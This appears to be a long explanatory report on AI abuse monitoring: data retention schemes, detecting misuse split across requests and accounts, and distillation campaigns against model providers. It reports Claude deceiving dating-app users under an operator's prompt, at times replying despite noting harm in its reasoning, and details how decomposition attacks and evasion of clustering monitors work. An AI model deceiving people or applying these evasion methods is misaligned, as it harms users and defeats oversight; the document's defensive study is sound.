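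The public beta began in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service was still to come. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

| | PSP with ZDR | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Prompts and answers, which it analyses over a rolling window |
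| Where the data sits | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, if it turns on its own key | Customer, if it turns on its own key |
| What signal leaves | Category and severity, to OpenAI | A Safety Case without conversation text, to the customer |
| Who reviews flags | Customer, while OpenAI can act on the signal | Customer |

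### What remains in dispute

Anthropic was right that a provider can't find a pattern over time unless someone keeps records, and OpenAI accepts this in its design, which also keeps them for 30 days. OpenAI was right that the provider's staff don't have to hold or read those records. After EFS, the two companies' positions are much closer than they were in June.

Before EFS launched, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy to the customer's cloud isn't zero retention. This is a fair criticism of the name, and it also applies to PSP. A law firm, for example, can't keep a promise to delete its clients' documents within a week if it has to store prompts containing them for 30 days.

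The case for keeping data for some period is stronger than the case for making that period 30 days. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that this means 30 days. Anthropic also didn't say how long the rolling window in EFS lasts, so outsiders can't tell how far apart an attacker would have to space its requests to avoid detection. It would be easier to choose a retention period with figures on how many known cases would have been caught using seven or 90 days of records.

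The two systems may also differ in what they miss. To connect two requests, PSP needs a stored copy of both. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that it samples 1% of the exchanges its classifiers consider harmless. If an attacker sends 50 such requests, the chance that it stores at least two is

1 − 0.99^50 − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. For 500 requests, the chance is about 96%. Sampling would therefore probably catch large campaigns but miss small, careful ones, unless the classifiers flagged some of the requests. A system that stores all the traffic doesn't have this gap, but it creates a much larger collection of sensitive text for the customer to protect.

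EFS depends more on the customer's honesty, because flags go directly to the customer. If the abuser works in the customer's security team, or the customer is a front company, the alert warns the abuser. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting EFS to eligible organisations and still applying its real-time classifiers. With PSP, OpenAI at least learns that something serious has happened. But a category and a severity score are little evidence for suspending a bank, and OpenAI may have to rely on the bank to explain them.

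Customers also have to trust that only automated systems read the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that PSP is clearly feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two technologies that could help. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data hidden from the machine's operator while a program uses it, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved difficulties. Updates are difficult because a customer that checked last month's program has to check the new one too.

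### Current rules at four providers

The table gives the newest rules for business customers.

| Provider and date of rules | Default retention | Exemptions | Human review | Child abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Up to 30 days | ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, with approval | None under ZDR, except for images in the last column; possible for flagged content under Safety Retention | Keeps flagged images for manual review, even under ZDR |
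| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models, November 2026 | At least 30 days | EFS, or temporary ZDR for eligible customers | Only through controlled access, for example after a flag; none under EFS | No separate rule; keeps what the law requires |
| AWS, for Bedrock, November 2026 | Up to 30 days, for all Fable traffic and for flagged traffic to most OpenAI models | ZDR for eligible customers, which for Fable ends on 31 December 2026 | AWS staff may review flagged Fable traffic | May store and review flagged images and report them to the authorities |
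| Microsoft, for Azure OpenAI, July 2025 | No period stated | Modified abuse monitoring, with approval | Possible if automated review is uncertain or unavailable; none under modified monitoring | No separate rule stated |

The Bedrock rules come from AWS's documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, and AWS warns that services may differ between regions. The rules mention Fable 5 and 5.1 but not 5.2, which is slightly newer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the 30-day minimum to Fable 5.2 on every platform, so Bedrock customers should expect it too. AWS said on a page from April 2026 that Bedrock stored no prompts and that nobody reviewed them, so a compliance team that approved Bedrock on that basis needs to reassess that approval.

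Microsoft's rules are much older than the others, so a customer should confirm them before signing a contract. Under these rules, a system scores patterns of use, such as repeated jailbreak attempts, and then another model usually checks a sample of the flagged exchanges. The system doesn't store the exchanges that the model checks. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies instead to Claude models on Microsoft's Foundry, and a customer with zero data retention needs a separate Azure subscription to use the newest Claude models.

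The exceptions for child abuse images exist because the law requires providers to report apparent cases. An image classifier can flag a medical photograph by mistake, so even a hospital with zero data retention (ZDR) has to accept that an employee of the provider might see one of its images.

OpenAI's two exemptions, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention (ZDR), both exclude customer text from its abuse-monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still allows OpenAI's main text services to save answers for later use, but ZDR prevents this. Neither exemption covers every feature. Even under ZDR, files uploaded to OpenAI's file service stay there until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. Text that a model sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's own rules.

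### What a customer with ZDR takes on

Gogia says that zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of investigating to the customer. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. AWS warns that if it detects child abuse images, the law may require its customers to take further steps.

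The customer needs its own log. If a provider reports a high-severity alert and the customer has kept no text, neither company can find out what happened. The customer then can't show that the request was an approved security test, and may lose access as a result. An EFS or PSP store doesn't fully replace this log, because the provider designed it to detect abuse of the model, not to explain problems such as an undeserved refund.

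Someone also has to answer the alerts. Suppose a bank sends 500,000 requests a day and the monitoring opens one case for every 50,000. If each of the ten daily cases takes half an hour, an analyst needs five hours a day to review them, including weekends. The analyst also needs permission to read the conversations, which may include legal advice or details of an unannounced merger. A small company may not have anyone with both the time and the clearance, so a theft that starts on Friday night could continue until someone reads the alert on Monday.

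Many deployers don't need zero data retention (ZDR) for everything. OpenAI lets approved customers set it for each project, and Anthropic does this through separate workspaces. A hospital could use ZDR for an assistant that reads patients' files and ordinary retention for one that helps its web developers write code. The provider's reviewers could still investigate misuse of the coding assistant, and the hospital's own analysts would have fewer cases to review.

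## Finding abuse spread over many requests and accounts

Some abuse contains no single request that a filter should block, so a provider or deployer has to look for patterns in its records.

### A fraud made of ordinary conversations

One example is the China-based studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001. Its dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people. The studio sought customers in the United States and promised them real people, but Claude wrote the messages for about three in four of the profiles they saw.

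Customers had a limited number of matches and messages, and paid for more with coins they bought in the app. In its prompt, the studio instructed Claude never to admit that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

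The remaining profiles belonged to real people, so a customer with doubts could see a real person on a video call. The studio paid these workers for each message, video call and social media follow. Another company's model suggested three replies at a time for them to choose from, and a third model produced profile pictures. Each AI company could see only its own part of the operation.

Read alone, each exchange looked like role play with an AI companion. Many legitimate apps offer this and also tell the model to stay in character. Nothing in the text showed that the studio had promised its customers real people, or that it made money by keeping them talking. In nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude replied in character. In a few, including some in which customers disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still sent the reply.

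Message volume was also a weak sign of abuse. The 2.36 million messages in two weeks averaged roughly 36 a day per persona, which an active human dater could match. The accounts were easier to recognise than the conversations, because most came from reseller networks. Anthropic's general detection of account abuse often stops such accounts, and can do so without anyone spotting the fraud in a conversation.

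Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google. The studio had also deceived the app stores. Its apps showed a special interface only during review, and the studio varied the names inside their code so that the stores' similarity checks would not connect them.

### Why most flags are false

Even when individual requests are harmful, a flag on one of them is weak evidence, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Each day it produces

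100 × 0.95 = 95 true flags, and
999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false ones.

Under 2% of the flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, investigators would need about 425 hours a day to check them all, which is full-time work for more than 50 people.

A better classifier helps, but for half of its flags to be correct, it would have to catch 95% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging only about one harmless request in 10,500. Even at the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, this service would get 500 flags a day, and at least 400 of them would be false.

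### Counting flags by account

Counting the flags on each account gives much stronger evidence. Suppose every account sends 200 requests, and staff investigate any account with ten or more flags. The table shows the average number of flags the same classifier would produce for four kinds of account, if 10% of the penetration tester's legitimate requests look enough like attacks to be flagged.

| Account | Harmful requests | True flags | False flags | Total |
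|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker with one account | 40 | 38 | 0.8 | 38.8 |
| Penetration tester | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| One of an attacker's 40 accounts | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.95 |

The first two rows are easy to tell apart. If errors are independent, the chance that an ordinary customer gets at least ten flags is

Σ C(200, k) × 0.005^k × 0.995^(200 − k), for k from 10 to 200,

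where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 200. This comes to roughly one in ten million. The service has 5,000 such accounts a day, so it would wrongly investigate one every five or six years. The attacker with 40 harmful requests would almost never escape.

Real results are worse because a classifier's errors on the same account are not independent. If it misclassifies one of the penetration tester's requests, it will probably misclassify the next, because both are about the same kind of work. The tester therefore exceeds the threshold more than 99% of the time. The service could compare testers with other testers, or use a higher threshold for accounts it has vetted for security work.

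The attack in the last row is harder to detect. An attacker who spreads 40 harmful requests over 40 accounts gets about two flags on each. Lowering the threshold to two flags would not help, because 26% of ordinary customers would also reach it. The service has to discover that the same attacker controls all 40 accounts.

### Scores that build up over time

Some ready-made tools count violations by user. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) describes a rule that raises an alert when Amazon's filter records more than one violation by the same user, with the same model, within an hour. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of requests, a person who sent ten messages in an hour would trigger the rule by accident about 0.1% of the time, but a program that sent 200 would trigger it 26% of the time. The rule therefore suits a chat product much better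 than an automated one.

Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a dashboard that lists users whose behaviour has repeatedly led to blocked content. If the deployer doesn't send information about the user with each request, the dashboard cannot distinguish an abusive user from everyone else.

A running score can also add more points for serious flags and let old points fade, for example by halving the total every week. Occasional false flags then never build up into a high score, but a patient attacker can wait for the points to fade.

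Running scores are less effective when the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless. The attacker sends the parts to a strong model and combines the answers, often with a weaker model that has no safeguards. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps the attacker. The researchers filtered 4,800 generated questions, keeping 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity that models with safety training refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered the biology questions correctly 1.3% of the time when asked directly and 50.6% of the time when the attack split them up.

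The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on the separate parts and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

They then kept a list of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and had a model judge the list as a whole. This raised the trained classifier's score to 0.79. A larger general-purpose model improved more, from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent, because an attacker can push harmful prompts off a list of recent ones by sending harmless requests. The method needs only one extra model call for each request. But an attacker who sent enough harmless requests could still drive up false positives, and the method assumes the provider can trace every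 request to one user.

### Judging a whole session

An agent may take dozens of steps in one session, so a monitor can also judge the session as a whole. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. Some contained a harmful task that the user had split into three to thirteen requests, and others contained a prompt injection.

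Whether the monitor was asked to judge the content of the conversation or the agent's latest action made a large difference on prompt injections but little on split tasks. On split tasks, the AUCs were 0.96 for content and 0.95 for the latest action. On prompt injections, judging content scored 0.52, little better than chance, while judging the latest action scored 0.985. The harmless transcripts in the prompt injection test also contained injected instructions, but the agent had refused to follow them, so only its actions distinguished them from the harmful transcripts.

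Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless sessions. However, in only 14% to 50% of cases did the first alarm come between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work. Early alarms matter most if they stop the agent automatically, but an investigator who has time to keep watching may find them useful.

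With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of sessions in which the agent refused the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed. A provider looking for persistent attackers may still want to record these sessions, but it shouldn't treat a refused request as a completed attack.

These figures come from transcripts written by a single model, so real sessions may give different results. Allowing false alarms on 10% of harmless sessions is also generous, because a service with 5,000 such sessions a day could get 500 false alarms.

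### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

To find an attacker with many accounts, a provider can look for accounts that use the model in similar ways. Software first turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then sorts the conversations into clusters. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that does this and writes a short description of each cluster.

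*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of abuse that the tool found. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. In the other, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt for sexually explicit role play. A small number of authorised staff then examined the accounts and confirmed they were working together. The keyword requests would have been especially hard to catch one at a time, because writing keywords is ordinary marketing work.

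Clustering after the event is too slow to stop an attack in progress. The espionage group GTG-1002 split its operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic had to piece together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a similar attack and a real-time monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026).

In one attack, a weaker model planned a hacking task and split it into small pieces, which it described as routine engineering and gave to separate copies of GPT-5.2. The weaker model solved none of the hard test tasks by itself, but solved between 37% and 40% with this help. An ordinary monitor that examined one conversation at a time caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

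The new monitor works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system compares the request's embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model examines the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

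Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The last step also rarely runs, so about 99% of requests took little longer than with the ordinary monitor. The table shows results on simulated traffic. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
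|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering clearly helps, but these results are far from what a large service needs. The service in the base-rate example had about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, and refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations would disrupt 14,700 in every million. A provider could use the monitor to choose cases for investigation rather than to refuse requests.

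Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could split an attack across several clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to search a group of related clusters instead of one. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks better than expected, because attackers tried variants of the same jailbreak from different accounts.

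### The limits of looking only at text

Comparing wording is a poor way to link requests when someone splits a task into very different parts. Questions about overloaded circuits, old wiring and burning cables could come from an electrician or from someone planning arson. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to place the parts of the same harmful task close together even when their wording differs. A second model recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and reuses the earlier decision, which reduces false positives. The system uses no information about accounts.

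TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests on data drawn from a collection of 3.62 million requests. In a version of the test with one attack per task, it first intervened at request 2.65 on average, so an attacker typically got one or two answers. It handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors. One processor could store about 6 million past requests, or about an hour of traffic at that rate. Merging similar entries lets the memory cover a longer period, but an attacker can also wait longer between requests.

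A second study with the same lead author makes these results look much weaker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 91 hacking tasks that split into 365 pieces of code. It also included 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. A defence could block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. At the setting chosen for these limits, TwinGate stopped no attacks. The best practical method that stayed within the limits in the main test let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt.

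The difficulty is that identical records can have different explanations. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one piece of a program. They could belong to three students, or to one attacker who will combine the answers somewhere else, and the provider receives the same requests either way. If it can't tell which requests are the attacker's, it has to block innocent ones too. Suppose it would have to block D innocent requests to stop every harmful task, but can afford to block only B on average. The researchers prove that the attacker's success rate on a single attempt can't then be pushed below

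1 − B/D.

One version of the test included one innocent request for each of the 365 pieces, and stopping all 91 tasks meant blocking 91 innocent requests. A provider willing to block only 1% of the innocent requests, or 3.65 on average, would still let about 96% of attacks succeed.

The provider does much better if innocent users have established accounts that often ask for the same kind of code, because it can then be suspicious of a new account that asks for it. In the most favourable case, this stopped every attack that was tried only once, but also stopped about 0.8% of innocent requests. Attackers can try again from another new account, however, and their success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

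The result depends on innocent people asking for the same pieces and on the attacker leaving no connection between accounts. Nobody has published how common such innocent requests are in real traffic. Many real attackers are less careful about connections, so the study strongly supports collecting evidence other than text. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably and making new ones harder to create, as payment and identity checks do.

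More material for testing monitors is becoming available. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) split 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six parts each, then ran three safety classifiers on each part separately to check whether it looked harmless. A team that tests its own monitor on such tasks should add innocent requests for the same parts, because otherwise a monitor can score well by blocking a whole subject.

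### Linking accounts

| Evidence | What may suggest one operator | Innocent explanation | How an adversary avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card or billing details | A company pays for several teams | Virtual or stolen cards |
| Network | The same address or rented server | An office, university or mobile network | Proxies that use home internet connections |
| Timing | Accounts work and stop together, or one starts when another loses access | Colleagues keep the same hours | Random delays |
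| Text | The same unusual prompt or output format | A popular template or tool | Rewording |

One matching detail is rarely enough to link two accounts. The 5,000 accounts in the earlier example form about 12.5 million pairs. If two unrelated accounts had a one-in-10,000 chance of matching on some detail, the provider would expect about 1,250 accidental matches. If it required two independent matches, each with that chance, it would expect only about 0.1 pairs to match by accident. But real matches are often not independent. Colleagues may share a card, an office network and a prompt template, so a customer's explanation can be more useful than a third match.

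Linking software can treat each account as a point and connect any two that have enough details in common. A connected group may be run by one operator. The software should give little weight to details that thousands of people share, because otherwise one university's network address could join all its students into a single suspicious group.

After a ban, a sudden rise in similar requests from other accounts may show where the operator has gone. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in the Alibaba distillation case, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. But some of the accounts in this case also carried requests from other companies, so linked accounts can come from one supplier but serve several unrelated customers.

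### What investigators add

Software can find a group of similar accounts, but a person usually has to work out who is behind it and whether there is an innocent explanation. OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how investigators combine small clues. The users of one group of accounts drafted emails in the name of employees of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, worked mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. Each clue has an ordinary explanation, but together they suggested that the users were in mainland China.

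Investigators can also check a user's claims outside the service. In another case, scammers posed as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms had licences, and some of their street addresses did not appear to exist. A classifier that examined only the text of a polite letter from a lawyer would have missed this evidence.

Sometimes the decisive link comes from another organisation. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another case in the report, OpenAI connected accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the accounts' users posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. A deployer can look for similar links on a smaller scale by comparing suspicious accounts with refund records, complaints and reports from its provider.

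Investigators also have to judge how far to believe what they read. OpenAI banned a group that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The group used ChatGPT to write daily reports estimating how much money it could take from each victim. The reports suggested that the group was dealing with hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify the figures, and workers in such an operation may exaggerate to please a supervisor, so the reports were weaker evidence of the fraud's size than of the fraud itself.

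### The privacy objection

Every method in this section requires collecting more information about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A running score is a record of each user's suspicious behaviour. Linking accounts can also reveal that the same person uses one account for work and another for questions about an illness. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and their finding about refused requests shows that it can flag many people whose requests the model would have turned down anyway.

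Clio reduces this intrusion by letting staff look at groups of conversations before individual users. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, Clio removes personal details from its description of each conversation, groups the descriptions and discards clusters with few conversations or users. Another model then grades each cluster's summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. Staff can learn that hundreds of accounts use the same odd prompt without having to read anybody's messages.

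This protection makes abuse harder to detect. If the system discarded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, it would miss the attacker who sent 40 harmful requests from 40 accounts. A provider could allow smaller clusters for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and keep the higher minimum elsewhere. It would still have to read some conversations before banning anyone, since a summary can be wrong.

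A provider may be able to keep flags and embeddings for longer than the messages themselves, but both still need protection. An embedding preserves much of a message's meaning, and a list of flags can damage someone's reputation even when most of the flags are false.

This approach is less useful to small deployers. In a product with 300 users, a cluster large enough to hide any one person would contain a large share of the customers. A small deployer might do better to count rejected actions and repeated filter flags, and to read conversations only when those counts suggest abuse.

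## Protecting the model from copying, theft and tampering

Organisations that build a model, or fine-tune one by training it further on their own data, must also protect the model itself. A rival may use its answers to build an imitation, an intruder may steal its weights, and an attacker may tamper with the data or software that goes into it.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the same text. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the total

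−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …,

where each p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gives a 20% chance adds 1.61 to the total. Once the student gives it an 80% chance, it adds only 0.22. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new prompts as the teacher would.

A model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer, is often the most valuable material to copy. Providers usually hide the full reasoning or show only a summary, because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from final answers alone.

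Developers have good reasons to distil models. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distillation can produce small models that run on a phone, answer faster or specialise in one task. A developer that distils its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal activity, which outsiders can't see.

Unauthorised distillation breaks the provider's terms. Most of the campaigns in this section also used false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys, which is dishonest whatever one thinks of distillation. But a company can also break the terms by accident, so anyone who plans to fine-tune a model on a hosted model's answers should first check whether the terms allow it.

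### The recorded campaigns

The accusations go back to at least 2024. Just Security, a law and policy site, says that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that the operators wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. It also reported frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world.

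In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and given figures for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

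| Company and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 over ten days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No figure |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
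| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high.

Alibaba's figure also grew surprisingly fast. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had written to US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. Reaching 151 million by the end of July would have taken at least 122 million more. Even if the earlier count stopped on 1 June, that is an average of 2 million a day for two months, when the highest daily figure was nearly 3 million. Part of the increase is probably earlier traffic that Anthropic traced to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

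Some of the companies collected data from their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. The customers believed the answers came from Moonshot's model, Kimi, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. DeepSeek did much the same to selected people who used its models through coding tools. One of these users worked with data from a Russian defence agency, and the forwarded requests exposed valid passwords to a government database.

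Xiaomi used its own model to answer customers but later replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data. Most of this traffic began near the end of a free trial of Xiaomi's model, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect the sessions.

SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the customers' conversations with those models.

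### Replies and doubts

The US government supports Anthropic's main accusation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

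China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. When the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

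Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" for Chinese rivals. The first point is true but doesn't answer the accusation, which is about fake accounts and lack of permission. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, but so does SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

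Critics outside the Chinese government have also questioned the evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no proof that Moonshot had used distillation to make Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The timing partly supports their doubts. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable came out on 9 June, only 44 days before Shen's article about K3 appeared on 23 July, and Anthropic suspended Fable for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but could hardly have built the whole model from them.

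The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September, but R1 had been available since January. The agencies also count gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published the model's weights under a licence that permits distillation.

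Anthropic's evidence looks stronger because it includes more than volume. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software, and Zhipu's employees switched to other models because they judged the safeguards weaker. These details suggest some of the accused companies' staff did their own work in accounts Anthropic could examine. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders still have to trust its attribution.

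Proof that a company collected answers would also not show how much those answers improved its models. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that a White House memo in April said copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals.

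An imperfect copy could still be dangerous, because it learns the original model's skills but not its safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when few of the exchanges collected to train it concern those subjects. This is a good reason to worry about distillation, but it applies equally to any capable model released without safeguards, copied or not.

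### Detecting a campaign and deciding when to ban

The US agencies recommend that providers look for accounts that use their maximum allowance immediately, and for subscriptions that produce far more traffic than one person could. Providers may also find signs of copying in the content of the requests, for example if thousands of accounts ask for step-by-step reasoning in the same unusual format. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that every common method of distillation also has honest uses. A school might ask a model to grade essays and explain each mark, and a rival could use the same request to learn how the model judges quality.

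Banning accounts one at a time rarely stops a campaign. In the Alibaba case, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation first, so that it can ban them together. The collection continues while Anthropic investigates, and at Alibaba's peak rate, a week of investigation would have allowed about 20 million more exchanges. Anthropic now also acts faster where it can, and has banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026).

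An operator may spread its work across several providers, and the agencies want model makers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see. In May, Tom Uren doubted that the US government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories much (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The largest campaigns Anthropic has recorded took place over the next three months.

When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. This makes each fake account more expensive, but it also affects honest customers whose staff are travelling. Limiting access to approved organisations seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are restricted in this way.

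### Making the answers less useful

A provider can also reduce what a distiller gets from each exchange. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second student failed 44% more problems than the first, but it still solved most of them. Without the score of an untrained student, it isn't clear how much of the benefit the summaries removed.

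Distillers responded by trying to make Claude write out the hidden reasoning. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Anthropic's classifiers now screen for such attempts and block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

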